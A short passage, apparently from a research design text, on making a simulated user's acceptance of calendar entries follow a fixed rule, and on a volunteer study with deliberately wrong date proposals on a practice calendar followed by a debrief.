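A language model playing Ruth might reject wrong calendar entries that she would accept, so her decisions should follow a fixed rule, as in Proactivity-Gym, and the model should only word her replies. To set that rule, researchers could ask volunteers to work with an assistant that sometimes proposes the wrong date. They would use a practice calendar, so that nobody misses a meeting, and tell the volunteers about the errors afterwards.
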